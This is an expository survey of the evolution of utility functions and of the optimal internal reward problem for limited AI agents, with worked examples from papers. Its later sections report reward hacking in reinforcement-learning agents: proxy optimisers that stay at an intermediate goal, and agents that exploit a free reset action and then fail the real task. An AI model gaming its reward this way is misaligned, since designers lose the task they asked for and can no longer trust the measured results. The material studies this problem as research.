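The signals determine which of the two dominates. Suppose c(x) = x²/2, λ = 3/4 and s = 10. If t = 14, the individual chooses 11 units of effort. By its own estimate, more effort would raise its fitness at a rate of 14 − 11 = 3 per unit, but the extra terms in its utility make effort feel worse by 3, so it stops. If t = 6, it chooses 9 units. It expects more effort to lower its fitness at a rate of 3 per unit, but the extra terms make effort feel better by the same amount. Work therefore feels harder than its fitness cost to an individual who is more optimistic than the inherited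 signal, and easier to one who is more pessimistic.

Rayo and Robson suggest that this is why a 10-kilometre walk seems less tiring with a magnificent view than on the way to work. The illustration is loose, since nobody has estimated λ for either walk.

### Where the theorem stops

The theorem requires that higher signals point to higher values of σ, that a higher σ makes it worthwhile to do more of every action, and that each action has diminishing returns. If there are several actions, doing more of one must not make another less valuable. Two foods that supply the same nutrient would break that condition. A suitable utility function may still exist in such cases. Rayo and Robson find that one almost always does when there are finitely many states and no more signals than states, though it may not have the same simple form.

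The individual also has to understand how fitness depends on x and σ, draw the right conclusions from t and then choose perfectly, which is a lot to expect of an animal. Samuelson and Swinkels's agent is less capable, and the best utility function reduces its mistakes but does not eliminate them.

Rayo and Robson's individual must also not infer s from its own tastes. Suppose the fat-storing animal noticed its craving, correctly inferred that s = 10, and revised its estimate of σ from 14 to 11. If it still had the craving, it would maximise −(x − 11)² − 3(x − 10)² and store 10.25, because it would count the inherited information twice. Samuelson and Swinkels doubt that our ancestors reasoned this way, but they recommend that people today treat some feelings as evidence, such as food cravings in pregnancy or unease about a business deal.

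Inherited goals can become harmful if the environment changes. Suppose the ideal amount of fat shifts by b but the inherited signal stays the same. With the same variances as before, the animal with the extra term has an expected fitness of −(0.75 + 0.5625b²), while one that cares only about fitness still gets −3. The extra term raises expected fitness if the shift is smaller than 2 and lowers it if the shift is larger.

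Rayo and Robson acknowledge that the mechanism may no longer be optimal in modern conditions, citing contraception. The desire for sex used to produce children even if nobody wanted them, but contraception breaks that connection. Samuelson and Swinkels similarly advise resisting the urge to gain 20 pounds before winter, since people today are much less likely to starve.

### Too few births to learn from

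Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, gives a different reason for caring about food. An individual who judged each way of life by the number of offspring it produced would have too few births to learn from. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, illustrate this with two options that each produce either one or two offspring. The probability of two is 2/3 for option A and 1/3 for option B. Someone who tries each option once, picks the one that did better and settles ties with a coin flip will wrongly choose B a third of the time. After five trials of each, the error rate would still be about 14%.

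Individuals with an inborn preference for A always choose correctly. They average 5/3 offspring, compared with 14/9 for those who choose after one trial of each. If both groups started at the same size, the first would be about twice as large as the second after ten generations.

*Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson, 2001) analyzes a *bandit problem*, in which an individual repeatedly chooses between options with unknown food payoffs. Each amount of food leads to a certain expected rate of offspring. An individual whose utility function values each amount at that rate can do as well as possible by following a simple rule of thumb, without any beliefs about probabilities. Conversely, any rule that does as well as possible whatever the payoffs must behave as if it used this utility function. Robson compares this to computer chess, where a program assigns points to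 pieces because it can't calculate every line through to checkmate.

Samuelson and Swinkels regard this explanation as complementary to theirs, and both can be true. Food is a useful goal in Robson's model because people eat much more often than they have children, so they can learn faster from meals. In the other two models, the individual doesn't learn from repeated outcomes.

### Happiness as a measuring instrument

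In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, Rayo and Becker (2007) ask how happiness should depend on success if the brain can't measure happiness precisely. They assume that happiness has limits, set here at 0 and 1, and that people can't tell two options apart if the difference in expected happiness is too small.

Suppose a gatherer can't notice differences in expected happiness below 0.05. One tree yields 10 kilograms of fruit on average and another yields 9, each with a standard deviation of 1. If happiness rises evenly from 0 for no fruit to 1 for 100 kilograms, the trees give an expected happiness of 0.10 and 0.09, and the gatherer can't tell which is better. If happiness instead jumps from 0 to 1 at 10 kilograms, the expected values are 0.50 and 0.16, and the gatherer can easily tell that the first tree is better.

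The jump has to move when conditions change. In a good year, when the trees yield 20 and 19 kilograms, both would almost certainly exceed 10, and the gatherer would again see no difference. As the limit on perception becomes very small, the best place for the jump is the output the individual should expect from the best available choice. If good conditions tend to persist, last year's harvest may be the best guide to that output, so people get used to success. If neighbours share the same weather, their harvests also help to predict it, so people compare themselves with others.

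Rayo and Becker also combine the two effects. In one case, the reference point is the individual's own previous harvest plus the change in the neighbours' average. Someone who picked 10 kilograms last year, while the neighbours' average rose from 12 to 15, needs 13 to be happy this year. If the average then stays at 15, it no longer raises the reference point, so the individual also gets used to the neighbours' success.

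Rayo and Becker assume that individuals pursue tangible goals such as food, wealth and sex, and then work out how to reward success. Their account therefore explains how people's satisfaction varies with success better than it explains why they care about fruit at all.

It also bears on a dispute over whether people choose badly when they fail to foresee that they will get used to things. In a 1998 study that Robson and Robalino describe, David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman found that students in Michigan and Los Angeles were about equally satisfied with their lives, although the Michigan students expected people in Los Angeles to be happier. Schkade and Kahneman saw this expectation as an illusion that could lead someone to move by mistake. Robson and Robalino reply that the expectation may be the right guide for deciding whether to move, and the adapted feeling the right guide for later decisions.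 If so, moving may serve biological success, but a person who moved to be happier could still be disappointed.

### Evidence and later criticism

Rayo and Robson extend their model to an individual who can see what another chose. With the variances from the fat-storing example, the second individual should shift its choice by 0.8 units for each unit the first one shifts. If the inherited signal is less precise, with a variance of 3, this falls to 0.67. Rayo and Robson relate this result to experiments by Michael Cook and Susan Mineka, in which monkeys readily learned to fear snakes by watching a frightened monkey but were much harder to teach to fear flowers. The model fits these results if inherited information is more precise about snakes than about flowers, but the experiments predate the model, so they are not an independent test of it.

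Vromen's *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis* (2003) questioned Robson's account of how people evolved fixed utility functions and the ability to choose flexibly by them. There is some evidence that brains physically represent something like utility. Robson and Robalino cite a 2014 experiment that estimated the utility of juice for two monkeys from their choices between gambles. When the monkeys received unexpected juice, the firing rates of their dopamine neurons closely followed the estimated utility curve. This result can't distinguish between explanations of why juice has utility.

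Schulz (2014) objects more generally that reasoning from fitness to utility, or back, is convincing only in special cases.

In *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, Korb and Brumley (2015) tested Samuelson and Swinkels's model in a simulation. They accept that utility makes up for poor predictions, but they accuse the economists of concluding that an action's utility has no relation to its fitness. That is unfair to Samuelson and Swinkels, who write that choices with a large expected value will tend to have a large utility. The objection applies better to a version of Rayo and Robson's abstract that Korb and Brumley quote. There, Rayo and Robson describe the view that people desire things in proportion to their contribution to fitness as "inaccurate". In the April 2013 version, they call this view "incomplete" and say that both an outcome's importance and the individual's ignorance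 of it matter.

Korb and Brumley placed 40 agents on a 41-by-41 grid. Each agent repeatedly chose between two actions, using its estimates of their success rates and an inherited utility for the first action. Successful agents reproduced, with small mutations. When the estimates couldn't evolve, the correlation between utility and fitness was positive if agents underestimated the first action's success rate, negative if they overestimated it, and about zero if they were accurate. The positive and negative correlations were tiny, at about 0.012 in size.

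In a second experiment, the result depended on whether utility or prediction began to evolve first. Among agents that initially underrated the first action, that action's average utility reached 0.84 when utility began first and 0.40 when prediction did. Korb and Brumley think that feelings evolved before the ability to predict, so they expect real utilities to be positively related to fitness.

The simulation kept both true success rates fixed within each run, so either one action was always better or the two were always equally good. Any utility large enough to make agents take the better action did equally well. Samuelson and Swinkels had set this case aside as trivial, because selection then only has to reward the right action. Testing their main result would require success rates that vary from one choice to the next, so that too strong a desire sometimes leads the agent to the wrong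 action.

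## Foraging agents that do better with a different reward

Natural selection gave animals tastes that partly make up for what they don't know, and designers of AI agents can try to do the same deliberately. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) asked when an agent serves its designer better by maximising a reward other than the designer's own. Most of their agents are simulated birds that look for worms under some limitation, such as being able to plan only a few moves ahead.

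### The optimal reward problem

The designer has a true objective, such as the number of worms eaten, and is free to choose what the agent maximises, its *internal reward*. The *optimal reward problem* is to find the internal reward that makes this particular agent do best on the true objective:

R\* = the R that maximises E[true return when agent G pursues R in environment M].

The agent pursues R, but the designer compares candidate rewards only by the true return they lead to. If the designer's own reward is among the candidates, the best candidate can't do worse than it. Sorg (2011) gives this as the method's basic guarantee in *The Optimal Reward Problem*. This guarantee follows directly from the definition, so only experiments can show how large the gain is.

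The theory compares four agents:

| | Limited agent | Unlimited agent |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's own reward | The usual design | Best possible result |
| Best internal reward | At least as good as the usual design | Best possible result |

An unlimited agent given the designer's own reward follows the best possible rule for turning past observations into actions, so no other reward can increase its true return. For limited agents, Sorg and colleagues conjectured that in many environments the best internal reward does strictly better than the designer's own. The benefit should then disappear as the designer lifts the limits.

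### Planning a few moves ahead

The first experiment uses a three-by-three grid. Each row is a corridor with a dead end on the right, and the bird can change rows only in the left column. A worm lies at the end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors.

The bird sees the whole grid and learns what its actions do, but it plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. The worm can be up to six moves away, and the plan must also cover eating it and receiving the reward, so planning eight steps ahead is always enough. A bird that plans fewer steps ahead and receives only a reward of 1 for each worm often finds no reward in any of its plans, so it moves at random.

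The candidate rewards combine eating with recency:

β₁ × (1 if the bird has just eaten) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c),

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. The second bracket is 0 for an action the bird took one step ago, 0.5 after two steps and 0.9 after ten.

Sorg and colleagues searched for the best reward weights at each planning depth from 0 to 9. At depth 0 the bird doesn't plan, so its reward makes no difference. From depth 8 upwards, the designer's reward was optimal. Between those depths, the best weights produced large gains. In some cases, a bird with the better reward ate at least as much as one that had the designer's reward and planned two steps further.

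### Food the forager can't see

In the second experiment, the bird can plan arbitrarily far ahead, but it observes only its location, whether it is hungry, and whether there is a worm on its square. It treats these facts as a complete description of the world, so it has no record of where it has looked since its last meal.

| Agent | Weight on eating | Weight on recency | Worms per step | Average steps per worm |
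|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random action | 0 | 0 | 0.0060 | 167 |
| Designer's own reward | 1 | 0 | 0.0000086 | 116,000 |
| Best internal reward found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 0.0745 | 13 |
| Unlimited agent | – | – | 0.1153 | 8.7 |

The bird with the designer's own reward did about 700 times worse than one that moved at random, eating fewer than two worms on average in 200,000 steps. Sorg reports that it tends to get stuck searching the same place.

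This happens because of how the bird learns. It assumes that an action it has never tried would change nothing, so untried actions look worthless. Once it has found a worm at the end of a corridor, it uses its past visits to estimate the chance of finding another there. But no new worm can appear there until the bird has eaten somewhere else. After one success and 99 failures, the estimate is still 1 in 100, which is better than the zero it expects from places it has never tried, so it keeps going back.

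The recency reward breaks this loop because the bird gets very little reward for repeating the same few moves. An action it hasn't used for ten steps earns 0.89, about six times the reward for a meal, so the bird leaves to search the other corridors. Sorg explains that recency needs this much weight because it must also outweigh the bird's false expectation that food is nearby.

The unlimited agent remembers which corridors it has already searched. A bird that does this and checks the nearest unsearched corridor first needs 8.7 steps per worm on average, which agrees with the unlimited agent's measured score. The agent with the best internal reward achieves 65% of that score, even though it has no memory of past searches and its model can't predict where the food is. Part of the remaining loss probably occurs because the recency reward also encourages useless actions, such as walking into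 a wall the bird hasn't tried lately.

### Other handicaps

The third experiment has a dark room covering two squares that the bird's location sensor can't tell apart. With the designer's reward, the bird keeps entering and leaving on the same side, expecting to come out on the other. The best internal reward penalises places where the bird's predictions have often been wrong, and adds a small bonus for actions it has seldom tried. With this reward, the bird takes the longer route around the room, and its score rises from 0.0138 to 0.0895 worms per step, compared with a best possible score of 0.0903 without using the room.

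In the fourth experiment, a fan blows the bird away from the worm, and the bird's model fails to capture this effect too. The same kind of reward raised the score from 0.0335 to 0.0806. The reward found for each environment also worked well in the other, with scores of 0.0896 in the dark room and 0.0782 with the fan.

The fifth experiment used a standard test problem in which a two-jointed arm has to swing its tip above a line. The learner stored its estimates at a limited resolution. Rewarding the height of the tip helped the learner finish the task sooner at every resolution except the coarsest.

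A short lifetime also limits an agent. In an experiment in Sorg's thesis, an agent can eat bait, worth 0.04, or carry it to a pond and eat a fish, worth 1. Learning to fish takes about 12,000 steps. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best internal reward strongly penalises eating fish, because the agent would have too little time left to benefit after learning to fish. From 26,000 steps onwards, the best reward penalises eating bait instead, which stops the agent from eating it on the way to the pond. With the designer's own preferences as its reward, the agent takes up fishing only if its lifetime is at least 40,000 steps.

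### When a means becomes an end

The swinging arm's reward depends on the height of its tip, which is a means to finishing, and not only on finishing itself. The best version was about h − 0.1, where h is the height of the tip and the finish line is at 0.5. An arm that could hold its tip at 0.4 would receive 0.3 per step forever, so it would have no reason to finish. The learner evidently didn't do this, because the reward would then have scored badly in the search.

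Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how badly such a reward can fail when an agent optimises it fully. Their example has three states:

| State | True reward per step | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Stay, or try to move on, which succeeds with a small probability ε |
| Intermediate goal | −1 | Stay, or move on to the final goal |
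| Final goal | M | Return to the common state |

The best policy always moves on. It spends ε/(1 + 2ε) of its time at each of the two goals, which gives an average true reward per step of ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε). With M = 100 and ε = 1/100, this is 0.97.

Another proxy is correct except that it gives the intermediate goal 1 instead of −1. Staying there earns a proxy reward of 1 per step, while moving on earns an average of (0.01 × 1 + 0.01 × 100)/1.02 ≈ 0.99, because the agent reaches the final goal only about once in 102 steps. An agent that maximises its average proxy reward therefore stays at the intermediate goal forever. Its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible.

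A proxy can go wrong in this way if it confuses a state's reward with its *value*, which also counts the rewards the state leads to. Formally, value is the total amount by which future rewards are expected to exceed the long-run average under the best policy. A proxy *conflates* the two to degree β if, apart from its scale and zero point, it equals

(1 − β) × reward + β × value.

In the example, if the common state has a value of 0, the intermediate goal has a value of 97.1 and the final goal 99.0. The intermediate goal's value is so high because it is only one step from the final goal. Even a little conflation raises its proxy reward a lot:

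| Degree of conflation, β | Proxy reward per step for staying | Proxy reward per step for moving on | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 0.03 | 1.94 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 97.06 | 1.92 | −1.00 |

The theorem is that for any positive degree of conflation, full optimisation gives an average true reward of −1 once M is large enough and ε small enough. The proof uses M > 9/β² and ε < β/3. For 3% conflation, this requires M above 10,000, but the table shows failure at M = 100, so these conditions are stricter than necessary.

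Standard reward learning can completely conflate reward with value. Suppose people compare single steps and prefer the one that leads to the higher-value state. If the learner treats their choices as evidence of immediate reward, then with unlimited data that links all the states, it learns a reward equal to the value function plus a constant. Marklund and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent with a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed at the top.

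Their theorem covers only the three-state example, and they acknowledge that a real learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. They expect similar trouble wherever the agent can rarely revisit its most rewarding states but can easily stay in unrewarding states that lead to them.

### One reward, two planners

Marklund's result is compatible with the foraging experiments. A short-sighted agent in the same three-state world illustrates this. It starts in the common state and always chooses the action with the highest expected reward at the next step.

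| Agent | True reward per step, given the correct reward | True reward per step, given 1 for the intermediate goal |
|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 0 | 0.97 |
| Optimises the long-run average | 0.97 | −1 |

With the correct reward, the short-sighted agent sees only the −1 ahead of it and never leaves the common state. With the wrong reward, it goes to the intermediate goal, where it sees the 100 ahead and moves on. It then gets the best possible result, although the same wrong reward makes the far-sighted agent do very badly. A designer who chose an internal reward for a weak planner would therefore have to choose again after improving the planner.

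Sorg and colleagues tested every candidate reward on the true objective, so a reward that left the bird sitting in one place would have lost to the designer's own. The three-state example includes no such test of its proxy. The recency reward is also hard to exploit by standing still, because it drops to zero when the agent repeats the same action in the same state at every step.

Another way to prevent lingering is *potential-based shaping*, which assigns each state a potential and rewards the agent for increasing it. The agent earns a bonus for moving to a state with higher potential and loses it on returning, so it gains nothing by going in circles. This leaves the best policy unchanged, which is a drawback when the agent is too limited to follow that policy. Sorg found that for some limited agents, the best reward is not of this kind.

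### Rewards with a ceiling

A designer might instead limit the total internal reward an agent can collect. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested this with a reward modelled on bodily needs. The agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. It has three needs, for exploring, grasping and opening, which grow over time and shrink when it sees a new view, picks something up or opens the door, respectively.

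Each of the agent's three needs h lies between 0 and 1 and starts at 0.5. The agent's *drive* is the sum of the squares of its needs, and its internal reward at each step is the decrease in drive. The total reward over an episode is therefore the starting drive minus the final drive. Since the drive cannot be negative, this total is at most 3 × 0.5² = 0.75.

Metoyer then added an action that resets all three needs to zero. An agent that only uses the reset still can't earn more than 0.75. On each of 200 sampled layouts, at least one route that solved the task was worth 1.46 or more in combined task and internal reward. The best routes used the reset once or twice and still reached the goal, so a perfect optimiser would have solved the task.

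The agents used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and mostly failed. They solved the task in 2 of 80 training runs with the reset action and in 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, the figures were 0 of 20 and 20 of 20. One setting of the first task allows a direct comparison:

| Reward | Runs solved, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 11 |
| Task reward and needs, no reset | 20 |
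| Task reward and needs, free reset | 1 |
| The same, with each reset costing 0.01 | 3 |
| The same, with each reset costing 0.1 | 20 |

An internal reward based on needs helped the agent a great deal until it could satisfy those needs directly, and then it did worse than with no internal reward. Metoyer had predicted that a cost of 0.1 would leave most runs unsolved, but with that cost all of them were solved again.

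The failed agents behaved almost at random rather than pressing reset all the time. Depending on the setting, they pressed it on 6% to 27% of steps, compared with 14% for an agent choosing at random. Metoyer suggests, but didn't test, that nearly random behaviour already collects most of the available relief, and that this frequent reward drowns out the rare reward for reaching the goal. The ceiling removes a perfect optimiser's reason to abandon the task, but these learners were far from perfect. An internal reward can thus harm a limited agent as well as help it.

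### Finding a good reward automatically

In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues searched through 54,000 reward functions for an agent that gets food from boxes. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best reward function penalised hunger less while a box was half-open (−0.01 instead of −0.05). The agent therefore practised opening boxes long before they held food, and was ready when the food arrived.

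Testing every candidate reward soon takes too much computation. Sorg developed a method that adjusts the internal reward's weights during the agent's life, in the direction that seems to raise the true reward. In *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018), Zheng, Oh and Singh extended the idea to agents that learn a policy directly. The agent learns to maximise the sum of the task reward and an internal one, while a second learning process changes the internal reward to increase the task reward alone.

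*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) applies the same principle to whole lifetimes across many tasks. *How Should an Agent Practice?* (2019) uses results from matches that count to improve the reward an agent follows in practice sessions, when it has no task reward. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) describes an evolutionary search for a measure of how interesting a mathematical idea is. The search scores each measure by the long-term results of an agent that follows it.

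All these methods need a way to measure the true objective, because the designer has to compare agents by what they actually achieve, usually over many trial runs. The designer can do this without knowing the best behaviour, and the agent doesn't have to know why its internal reward works. Sorg assumes that designers understand their own preferences. If a city could measure only highway speed, the search would pick whichever internal reward produced the fastest highway traffic and would not help with the side streets.

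The designer also needs some idea of the agent's limitation to propose suitable candidate rewards. A reward based on recency suits a bird that can't remember where it has looked, while a penalty for prediction errors suits one whose model is wrong in certain places. A standard exploration bonus isn't always a safe substitute. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) constructs a simple environment where agents that fully maximise several common exploration rewards gather less information than they could.

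The trial runs must also resemble the conditions the agent will face later. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), Metoyer ran an automatic search over rewards for four general events: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing something. The search used two training tasks and took 1,560 training runs. The table shows how the chosen reward did on a third task that the search had never used:

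| Reward | Average success rate during training | Runs solved, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 0.004 | 0 |
| Reward found by the search | 0.457 | 4 |
| Hand-made reward that names the right key and door | 0.768 | 20 |

The searched reward carried over to a new task, but a reward hand-made by a designer who knew which events mattered there did considerably better. The hand-made reward also had the advantage of a growing need to open the door, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the designer's knowledge.

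Metoyer then gave one of the two training tasks a free reset action that had not existed during the search. The searched reward's average success rate on that task fell from 0.83 to 0.14, below the 0.29 for the task reward alone. He recommends putting anticipated exploits into the search environments, but this would not protect an agent against exploits that nobody anticipated.
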